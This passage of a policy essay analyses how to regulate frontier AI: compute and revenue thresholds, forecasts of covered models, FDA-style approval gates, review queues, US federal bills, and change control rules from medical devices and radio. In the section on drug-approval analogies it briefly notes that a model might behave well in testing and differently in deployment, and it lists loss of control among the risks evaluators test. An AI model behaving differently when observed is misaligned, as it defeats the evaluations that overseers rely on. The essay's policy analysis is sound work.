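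California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the original run. Developers above the threshold take on heavier duties if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

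Bommasani and Singer's group, which advised California's governor before SB 53 passed, argued that officials should be able to update thresholds by changing the measure itself as well as the number. It also argued that no single measure is likely to be enough. Developers can estimate compute before training because they have to budget for it, but test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. These later measures are better indicators of danger, but they come too late to trigger duties that apply during training. The group concluded that if a law uses compute at all, it should use it as an easy first filter to pick out models for a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier.

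Someone outside the company also has to be able to check the measure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many decided they were not. Cloud providers could in principle confirm how much compute a developer used. That gives compute an advantage over measures such as the size of the training data, which outsiders often can't see.

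### Permission to update is not enough

The United States has long had a technical definition of advanced internet service that officials were supposed to keep current. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, to check regularly whether Americans were getting such service, and in 2008 it made the check annual. In 1999 the FCC defined the service as 200 kilobits a second in each direction. It raised the standard to 4 megabits a second for downloads and 1 for uploads in 2010, to 25 and 3 in 2015, and to 100 and 20 in March 2024.

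The download figure rose 500-fold in 25 years, an average of about 28% a year. But the FCC raised it in only three steps, after gaps of roughly eleven, five and nine years. Raising it was difficult partly because each increase made the country's record look worse. After the 2015 change, 55 million Americans, or 17% of the population, officially lacked broadband, even though no one's connection had become slower.

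An outdated AI threshold could leave a dangerous model without review, whereas an outdated broadband standard mostly distorts statistics and subsidies. Yet California's Department of Technology can't change the AI threshold on its own, as the FCC could by voting to change its broadband definition. A legislature that wanted its threshold to move could write into the law a formula that changes the figure every year unless someone votes to stop it.

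### How many models cross

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers spend more on training. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They expected each year to add more models than the year before. With a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their forecast stayed at 14 to 16 models a year.

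Another forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), started from trends in investment, chip performance and how compute is spread among developers. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch estimated to be above 10^26. Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted only notable models, and it counted a base model and its later versions as one. For instance, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who had to treat each version as a new model would have more work than the forecast suggests.

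Kumar and Manning's forecast covers another two years. Epoch's date has almost arrived, but nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many models have crossed 10^26. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so public counts rely largely on outsiders' estimates. On 4 December 2026, one developer disclosed some information suggesting that those estimates had been too high.

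### Frontier models below the line

Kaplan disclosed in his article on measuring capability that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new records on capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to fast progress in algorithms and argues that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

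backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so leaving out that training doesn't explain why the models fall below 10^26. Vladimir Nesov replies in the thread that "most" in Anthropic's statement is consistent with the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more, and guesses that Claude Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26.

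Some models at or near the frontier are therefore not legally frontier models under SB 53. The law requires developers to publish a report on a new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents only if the model is above the line. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a line at 10^26 alone could miss highly capable models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that relying on this line had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

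A small extension of the standing example shows how a compute line loosens over time. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that better methods add 6 points a year with no extra compute. Then

score = 100 + 10 × log₁₀(C / C₀) + 6t

where C is the model's training compute, C₀ is the compute of today's leading model, and t is the number of years from now. To keep growing by 12 points a year, developers have to get the other 6 from compute, which means using about four times as much each year.

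If the regulator fixes the threshold at C₀, a model trained with just under that much compute scores 100 if trained today, 106 if trained in a year and 112 if trained in two years. The model trained in two years completes the dangerous task half the time and is still exempt. The developer 12 points behind the leader uses about a sixteenth of C₀ today and reaches C₀ in two years, when its model also scores 112. A threshold fixed at 100 on the index would cover that developer a year sooner.

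So a fixed compute line has a version of both faults. In the queue example, it covers one developer today, three in a year and five in two years, so the regulator's workload still grows, and the best exempt model gains 6 points a year. A regulator who notices only the growing workload will want to raise the line, although the capability of the exempt models is a reason to lower it.

### Raising the line or lowering it

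People who designed the early thresholds expected them to rise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. This was appealing because only a few companies could afford frontier training runs, perhaps once or twice a year each, and compliance would cost them little by comparison. Belfield was explicit that this depended on compute continuing to drive progress, and that significant improvements in algorithms would make the proposals much less motivating. Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence that such improvements have happened, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

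Since June 2026, Anthropic has supported a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish admits that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than they do, so more of its models probably fall between the two thresholds. He thinks this would be reasonable, IT之家 reports.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 for leading models. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he warns that the threshold would burden smaller developers and could help better-funded laboratories. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he had earlier criticised an Anthropic-drafted federal bill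 with the same threshold, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks is probably right about the direction. Epoch AI put the growth in compute for the largest training run at 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gap is about three years of growth. Many more companies will be able to do what leading developers did three years earlier. But this doesn't rebut McCandlish's argument, because the same improvements in algorithms that make 10^25 operations affordable also make models trained at that level more capable. A revenue test like California's would protect small companies more directly than a higher compute threshold, which would also exempt large companies with efficient methods.

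Americans had a similar argument in the 1990s over export controls on powerful computers. The government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in about 50 countries, including Russia and China, or above 7,000 to civilian buyers there. In July 1999 the government announced it would raise the limits to 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. It announced further increases to 12,500 and 20,000 in February 2000, and a single limit of 28,000 for both that August. The military limit had stayed at 2,000 for three and a half years, then rose fourteenfold in about thirteen months.

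Ordinary computers had caught up with the limits. In 1999, while the old limit of 2,000 MTOPS still applied to some exports, Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as having been classified as a weapon by the US government. Officials raised the limits largely because it was becoming impossible to keep such machines from foreign buyers. Raising them did not show that the machines were harmless in a weapons laboratory. The limits also applied to single machines, while buyers could link many small computers to do the work of a big one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure.

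Anyone who proposes raising an AI threshold should say whether the reason is that it covers too many harmless models or that it covers more dangerous models than reviewers can handle. Raising it doesn't reduce safety in the first case, but in the second it saves reviewers time without making the models any less dangerous.

The discussion on backslashN's thread applies the same worry to international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. If developers can build frontier models with less compute, a secret project could do so on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26. These figures are guesses, but they show that inspectors would need to know the least compute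 that can produce the ability they fear and how fast that amount is falling.

### Covering companies instead of models

A law could also cover a whole developer once its revenue, staff or spending on AI passes a certain size. This approach, often called entity-based regulation, suits some risks better than a threshold for each model, because a company's security, internal use of unreleased models and incident procedures usually affect everything it builds. If a law covered Anthropic as a company, the exact compute used for each Claude model would matter much less. The regulator could read revenue from audited accounts and wouldn't need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

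Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of deciding coverage by a company's overall size. Small organisations can build very influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and leading AI developers may have fewer employees than other large businesses. A threshold based on total revenue or headcount would also cover supermarkets and oil companies that are only trying AI out. A threshold based on AI development spending would exclude those companies, but a small developer with good methods could still fall below it.

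Spending lines loosen in the same way as compute lines. In the extended example, if the price of compute stays the same, then two years from now a developer with today's leading budget can train a model that scores 112. Three years from now, a quarter of that budget is enough. If compute gets cheaper, the required budget falls faster.

California's law applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a company test and a model test. A rich company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would have none of those duties. Covering developers that meet either test would close this gap, though the law would need a narrow definition of AI spending to exclude supermarkets.

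Size thresholds can also bring stricter supervision too late when a company grows fast. The US Federal Reserve supervises banks with more than $100 billion in total assets more strictly than smaller ones. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion at the end of 2021. It moved to the group for large banks in February 2021, but received its first ratings under the large-bank system only in August 2022. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, before its first official stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe downturn. Under the transition rules, that test would have come in 2024.

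In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they did find. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Barr also blamed the looser rules for mid-sized banks that the Federal Reserve had adopted in 2019. Slow transition was therefore only one cause of the failure, and stricter treatment in early 2021 might not have saved the bank. The size line did work, in that the Federal Reserve noticed when the bank crossed it, but the main duties were still not in place two years later.

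An AI law with a grace period could have the same trouble. Suppose a developer in the standing example crosses a fixed line at 100, has a year to prepare, and then waits six months for its first full assessment. By then its best model scores 118 and succeeds at the dangerous task 88% of the time. The regulator would do better to start the preparation before the developer reaches the main line, with a lower line at

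lower line = main line − growth rate × preparation time

If scores rise 12 points a year and preparation takes eighteen months, the lower line is 100 − 12 × 1.5 = 82 points. A developer that reaches 82 would begin setting up its testing and security, and could have its first full assessment on the day it reaches 100. The developer now at 88 has already passed the lower line. Even if it starts today, it will be at 106 when the preparation ends, so the regulator would have to shorten the preparation to a year or accept six months above 100 without a full assessment.

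## Choosing an approval gate before release

After deciding which developers to cover, a legislature must decide what they have to do before releasing a model. The lightest option is disclosure, where the developer publishes its test results and releases the model when it likes. Under registration, the developer must also tell an agency who it is and who owns it, and pays a penalty if it operates without registering. A heavier option is mandatory outside testing, where independent experts examine the model and the government may block the release if they find serious danger. Under a full licence, the developer can't release anything until the government agrees.

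| Gate | What the regulator must know | Who has to prove what | Error it risks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether the developer published what the law requires | Nobody has to prove anything about danger | A dangerous release that outsiders can see coming but can't stop |
| Registration | Who the developers are and how to reach them | Nobody has to prove anything about danger | A dangerous release, though the agency knows whom to call afterwards |
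| Outside testing with a power to block | How to read the test results, and how much danger is too much | The government must show that the model is dangerous | A dangerous release when the evidence is unclear |
| Full licence | Enough about each model to vouch for it | The developer must show that the model is safe | A costly delay when the evidence is unclear |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is poor, as it usually is for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and keeping a model off the market would cost its users $1 billion. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1%. If experts can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%, neither the government nor the developer can show whether it is above or below 1%. The developer can therefore release the model if the government has to prove danger, but has to wait if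 it must prove safety itself.

A licence can also apply well before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes schemes in which a firm needs explicit approval to market a product and sometimes to develop it.

### How drug approval works

The usual model for an AI licence is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep any new drug off the American market. A company first tests a drug on animals, and must register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug before giving it to people. Human trials proceed in phases, and the FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits an enormous application containing the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA staff review it, and the agency approves or refuses the drug. After approval, the agency can still require more trials, change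 the label or take the drug off the market.

The FDA's veto was once weaker. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide and repeatedly restarted the 60 days by asking for more data. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The 1938 rule had protected Americans from the drug only because Kelsey persisted. In 1962 Congress required explicit approval for every new drug, as well as evidence that it works.

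Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system approval regulation. The regulator makes a firm run tests and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the veto makes the tests informative. The FDA usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself, so companies run trials they would otherwise skip, and they use the agency's methods. Most of the cost of approval comes from these trials rather than from the agency's decision. Because the newest drugs earn the most, even a profitable company has to return with new ones, so it wants a good reputation with the regulators who will judge them.

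The law professor Amy Kapczynski argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies her point to AI. It adds that rich technology firms can budget for fines, so a fine motivates them less than losing access to the market would.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

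Frontier AI meets some of the conditions that make drug approval work. Carpenter and Ezell note that only a few well-known companies build the most advanced models, partly because training them is so expensive. Training also takes huge amounts of computing power, which data centre operators can notice, so a regulator would have some chance of catching an unlicensed project. Like drug companies, AI companies would probably want to stay on good terms with the regulator, since they depend on a stream of new models even more than drug companies depend on new drugs.

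The analogy with drug approval is weaker because an AI product is harder to define. A drug is one molecule, so data from thousands of patients can be pooled. Developers and their customers can change an AI model by training it further or building software around it, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Companies that build products on someone else's model may greatly affect its risks without having the information to test it properly.

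AI risks are also much harder to measure than drug risks. Researchers know that drugs often damage the liver and know how to detect and count such cases. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is very probably below one in 1,000. Evaluators can't release a frontier model 3,000 times to count how often it causes a disaster, so they rely heavily on red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests in finance. Regulators and firms ran such tests before the 2008 crisis but didn't imagine a big enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in testing but differently once people use it.

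An approval gate at release doesn't prevent thieves from stealing an unreleased model or its developer from using it internally, whereas a drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need permission for large training runs, or for operating the data centres that hold such models. Either requirement would mean a regulator has to know far more about the companies than it does now. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners at US government agencies in 2022.

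Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this makes approval regulation for AI impossible, because testing methods and the industry may both change. But training has become more efficient since 2024, so a regulator will find it harder to detect an unlicensed project from its computing use alone.

Frontier models also don't stay at the frontier for long, so a delay uses up far more of a model's useful life than of a drug's. A company can sell a drug under patent for years after a ten-month review. In the running example, a developer builds two better models while the first spends six months in review. Developers will therefore press hard for review deadlines.

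### Deadlines and fees

Drug companies also pressed for faster reviews, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and in exchange the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to decide on time. A 1997 revision shortened the target for standard reviews to ten months and kept six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA aims to meet these targets for 90% of new drugs, and that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The average can exceed the target because some drugs need more than one round of review.

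Faster reviews may have made drug approvals less safe. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied the deadlines in 2008 with the physician Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan Zucker. They examined approval times for new drugs going back to 1950 and found that, after the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched up in the last weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Their odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn.

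The estimates are very imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. The finding may also have an innocent explanation. Reviewers may take longest over the hardest cases, and those drugs would pile up near any deadline and might turn out worse however much time the reviewers had. The FDA rejected the finding, and the Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. FDA staff later disputed the data in a letter to the journal. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is hard to dispute, and it is at least reasonable to worry that a reviewer short of time will miss things.

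Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, proposed relying more on staffing and less on deadlines, without a return to slow reviews. User fees can pay for the staff, and for AI the revenue would grow with the number of models. But fees also give the industry influence over its regulator, a conflict of interest that critics of the 1992 law warned of from the start. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA and the companies negotiate new performance goals. A levy on all covered developers, set without their agreement, would be safer than a fee they can bargain over.

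An approval gate also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed AI framework with the opposite rule. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate a model before release, but it could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran late. The institute concludes that the gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. This is in effect the 1938 drug rule without the regulator's right to object, and if CAISI were understaffed, models would be released without anyone deciding that they were safe.

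### A queue of sixteen files

An agency can estimate the workload of a gate before it opens. Suppose that eight developers in the standing example need approval for every quarterly release and that each review takes six months. Then

open files = developers × releases per year × review time in years = 8 × 4 × 0.5 = 16

Each developer always has two models under review. The agency has to finish 32 reviews a year to keep up. If it can finish only 28, the backlog of unopened files grows by four a year and reaches eight after two years, which adds about three and a half months to everyone's wait.

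The two files from one developer are closely related, so some of the testing will carry over from one model to the next, which saves work. But the developer learns about problems late. If reviewers find a serious flaw in a model after six months, the developer will have submitted its successor three months earlier and be about to submit another, and both probably have the same flaw.

Several remedies would shorten either the queue or the wait:

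| Remedy | Open files | Months from finished model to release | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | Half a year of benefits from each model |
| Three-month reviews | 8 | 3 | Slow tests, and time to follow up surprises |
| Review of every second model | 8 | 6 or 3 | Any check on the models in between |
| A release every six months | 8 | 6 | Small steps, since each model now scores 6 points above the last |
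| Review of only four developers | 8 | 6 for those four | Any check on the other four |
| Reviews that start three months before training ends | 16 | 3 | Certainty that early test results describe the finished model |
| Automatic release after three months | 8 | 3 at most | The veto, whenever reviewers are late |

A scheme that reviews only every second model also needs a rule that each skipped model waits for its predecessor's approval. Otherwise, the developer could release the skipped model at month 3, while its weaker predecessor was still under review until month 6. The rule delays the skipped model by three months, as the table shows.

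Extra staff will clear a backlog, but they shorten a review only if they can work in parallel. If one test has to run for four months, doubling the team won't finish it in two. Extra staff are still essential if the number of covered developers grows. In the earlier example of a queue of developers, with the fixed line at 100, nine companies would need approval after two years and thirteen after three. If reviews took six months, there would be 18 open files after two years and 26 after three.

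I would be surprised

 if a new agency could hire and train people that quickly, which is one reason some proposals rely on private evaluators.

### Proposals in Washington

The federal government has a gate that is formally voluntary. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models so that they can find and fix software vulnerabilities, and it disclaims any intent to create a licensing regime. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that the vetting can last up to a month before release. The National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks for it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

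The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the order may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks because of export controls and returned with new guardrails, and OpenAI reportedly delayed ChatGPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Cato complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. This is a serious defect on Carpenter and Ezell's account of why approval works. A veto makes companies produce evidence because they know roughly what will satisfy the regulator, but if the standard is secret, they have more reason to lobby than to test.

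Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a statutory gate in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He had previously favoured disclosure because the form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, and a premature law could impose pointless work while missing the real dangers. He now thinks the evidence is clear enough, chiefly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. He wants rules modelled on those for aviation. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release on those grounds only.

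The powers proposed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) are milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. A manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until the government certifies it, whereas the framework offers lawmakers several ways to stop dangerous models. In one version, an agency could act only if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not rely on its own view of the risk, and might have to go to court for each remedy. This protects developers from arbitrary or political decisions, but it leaves the burden of proof with the government.

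Amodei would let either a government agency or private evaluators do the testing. In the private version, called a regulatory market, the government sets the standards and licenses and inspects the evaluators, and developers hire them to do the testing that the law requires. In the queue above, if eight evaluators each served one developer, each would have only two open files. The danger is that developers will pick the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random when the stakes are high. Random assignment would help a lot, but it would also remove much of the competition that makes this a market.

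The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with five original cosponsors from both parties, combines several of these gates:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the day of its release.
- Large developers would register each year and pay a fee, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating unregistered.
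- The largest developers would hire a licensed private verifier, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" and giving written reasons.

The July text has no approval step before release. Under a six-month reporting cycle, a developer in the standing example could release two models between consecutive regular reports. The verifier would have to send an extra report within seven days if it concluded that a new capability had invalidated an earlier finding, so oversight between regular reports depends heavily on how closely the verifier watches. The standard for acceptable risk is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As the earlier example with a 0.1% to 5% chance of disaster shows, that question may often have no provable answer.

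CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. State legislatures have also preferred less demanding approval gates. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of bills up to June 2026, found that modest measures close to existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

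Stronger bills have appeared since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three as of 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licence, requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. The other two are a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement if it came with published criteria and a right of appeal.

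### Licensing and its critics

Critics of licensing worry that delays could cause harm and favor large companies. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for one disease, because it could slow progress across the economy. Large companies can pay for lawyers and survive a long wait, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. When Amodei made his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

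Size thresholds address much of the worry about small firms. The July FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so small start-ups would be exempt. But any size threshold leaves smaller developers uncovered. The argument about delay is harder to answer, especially for long reviews. In the standing example, users lose 1 point of progress to a one-month review and 6 points to a six-month review.

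In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing wouldn't keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such scarce ingredient, they say, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To close that gap, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and then perhaps the publication of research. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released it. The government later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

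In the standing example, suppose a developer the gate doesn't cover is four months behind the leader. The leader finishes a model today and waits six months for approval. The other developer matches it after four months and releases immediately, so attackers get the ability two months before the reviewed model comes out. A gate that takes longer than the lag does not prevent misuse unless it covers the followers too.

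Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put effort into resilience. Anyone has long been able to download software tools that find vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. Defenders coped by using the same tools first, paying outsiders to report bugs, and fixing software faster. For biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and that the federal government has been slow to invest in any of this. They accept that voluntary evaluations before release can give defenders time to prepare.

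That concession narrows the disagreement. Briefly holding back a model is most useful when defenders get access to it in the meantime and fix what it can break. Anthropic points out in its framework that resilience measures such as stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure also take years to build, which in the running example is long enough for the dangerous ability to become reliable. As Carpenter and Ezell note, many industries already combine approval rules with liability law and other safeguards, so choosing a gate doesn't mean giving up those other protections.

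The main disagreement is about harms that defenders can't patch. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in effect, that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can guard those steps. If they are right, mandatory testing with a narrow power to block is probably enough. If more capable models help attackers past those steps too, the case for a full licence is much stronger, particularly for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded them.

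## Approving a stream of small changes

When growth is steady, each model differs little from the last, so an approval gate that reviews every release in full repeats much of its work. Exempting small changes from review would save effort, but it would allow cumulative drift, a large total change made of steps each too small to trigger review. In the standing example, models almost always succeed at the dangerous task after two years of releases that each counted as minor.

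Regulators of medical devices and radio equipment faced this problem long before AI, because manufacturers keep changing products they already have permission to sell. Some of their rules work fairly well, but one failed badly with artificial hips.

### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to apply again (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). This works poorly for software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a change control plan along with the device. The plan lists future changes and the tests for each, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

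FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The agency issued this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. It also covers whether software will apply the change automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
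- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, how the changes affect one another, and what they do all together.

At a webinar in January 2025, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software to work faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. If the manufacturer makes it 20% faster with no loss of accuracy, it can release the update without applying to the FDA again. If it then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to submit a new application, because the plan doesn't cover doses and the change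 could affect safety.

A plan can't change what the device is for, and the manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that if the change makes an update fail its tests, the manufacturer has to record the failure and drop the update. Breaking the plan can make it illegal to sell the device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

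The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Suppose a test let each update lower the cancer detection rate by 2 percentage points from the previous version. Ten updates could then each pass while together lowering the rate from 95% to 75%. A comparison with the original would stop this early. The comparison with the last version is still useful because it shows which update caused a problem.

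At least one manufacturer has worked this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original device, and its makers compared it with the previous version in specific patient groups.

### Few manufacturers use the plans

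Change control plans are still uncommon. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices, but in both, most devices had no plan.

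Nobody has established why. Dabek and colleagues found that both inexperienced and experienced manufacturers could get plans, and concluded that some barrier remains unidentified. When the guidance came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray suggested some possible barriers: a plan takes a lot of work up front, its permitted scope is unclear, and the FDA settles many questions in separate talks with each company, which could lead to inconsistent answers.

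Outsiders also can't always see what the FDA has agreed to. Public documents for 28% of the plans lacked at least one of four recommended elements: the list of changes, the test protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for telling users. These studies count plans and documents, so they don't show whether plans made updates faster or safer.

### Radio rules sort changes by effect

The FCC's rules for radio equipment don't require the manufacturer to predict its changes. A manufacturer gets a device certified once, and later changes fall into classes according to what they do to the radio signal. eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* gives the current rules:

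| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Software that doesn't affect the radio signal | Nothing, and anyone may make the change |
| Class I: the device performs at least as well as the manufacturer originally reported | Nothing |
| Class II: the device performs worse than originally reported but still meets the FCC's minimum rules | File test results and wait for acknowledgement before selling it |
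| Class III: new software changes the frequency range, type of signal or maximum power of a software-defined radio beyond what the FCC approved | File test results and wait for acknowledgement before loading the software |
| Changes to the basic frequency circuits or maximum power rating, apart from Class III changes | Apply for a new certification |

The size of a change to a product hardly affects whether the manufacturer must file with the FCC. A manufacturer can rewrite most of a radio's software without telling the FCC if the signal stays the same, but it must file if changing one line raises the power. The FCC proposed Class III because a software change could now alter a radio's output power without any change to the hardware (Federal Register, 2001).

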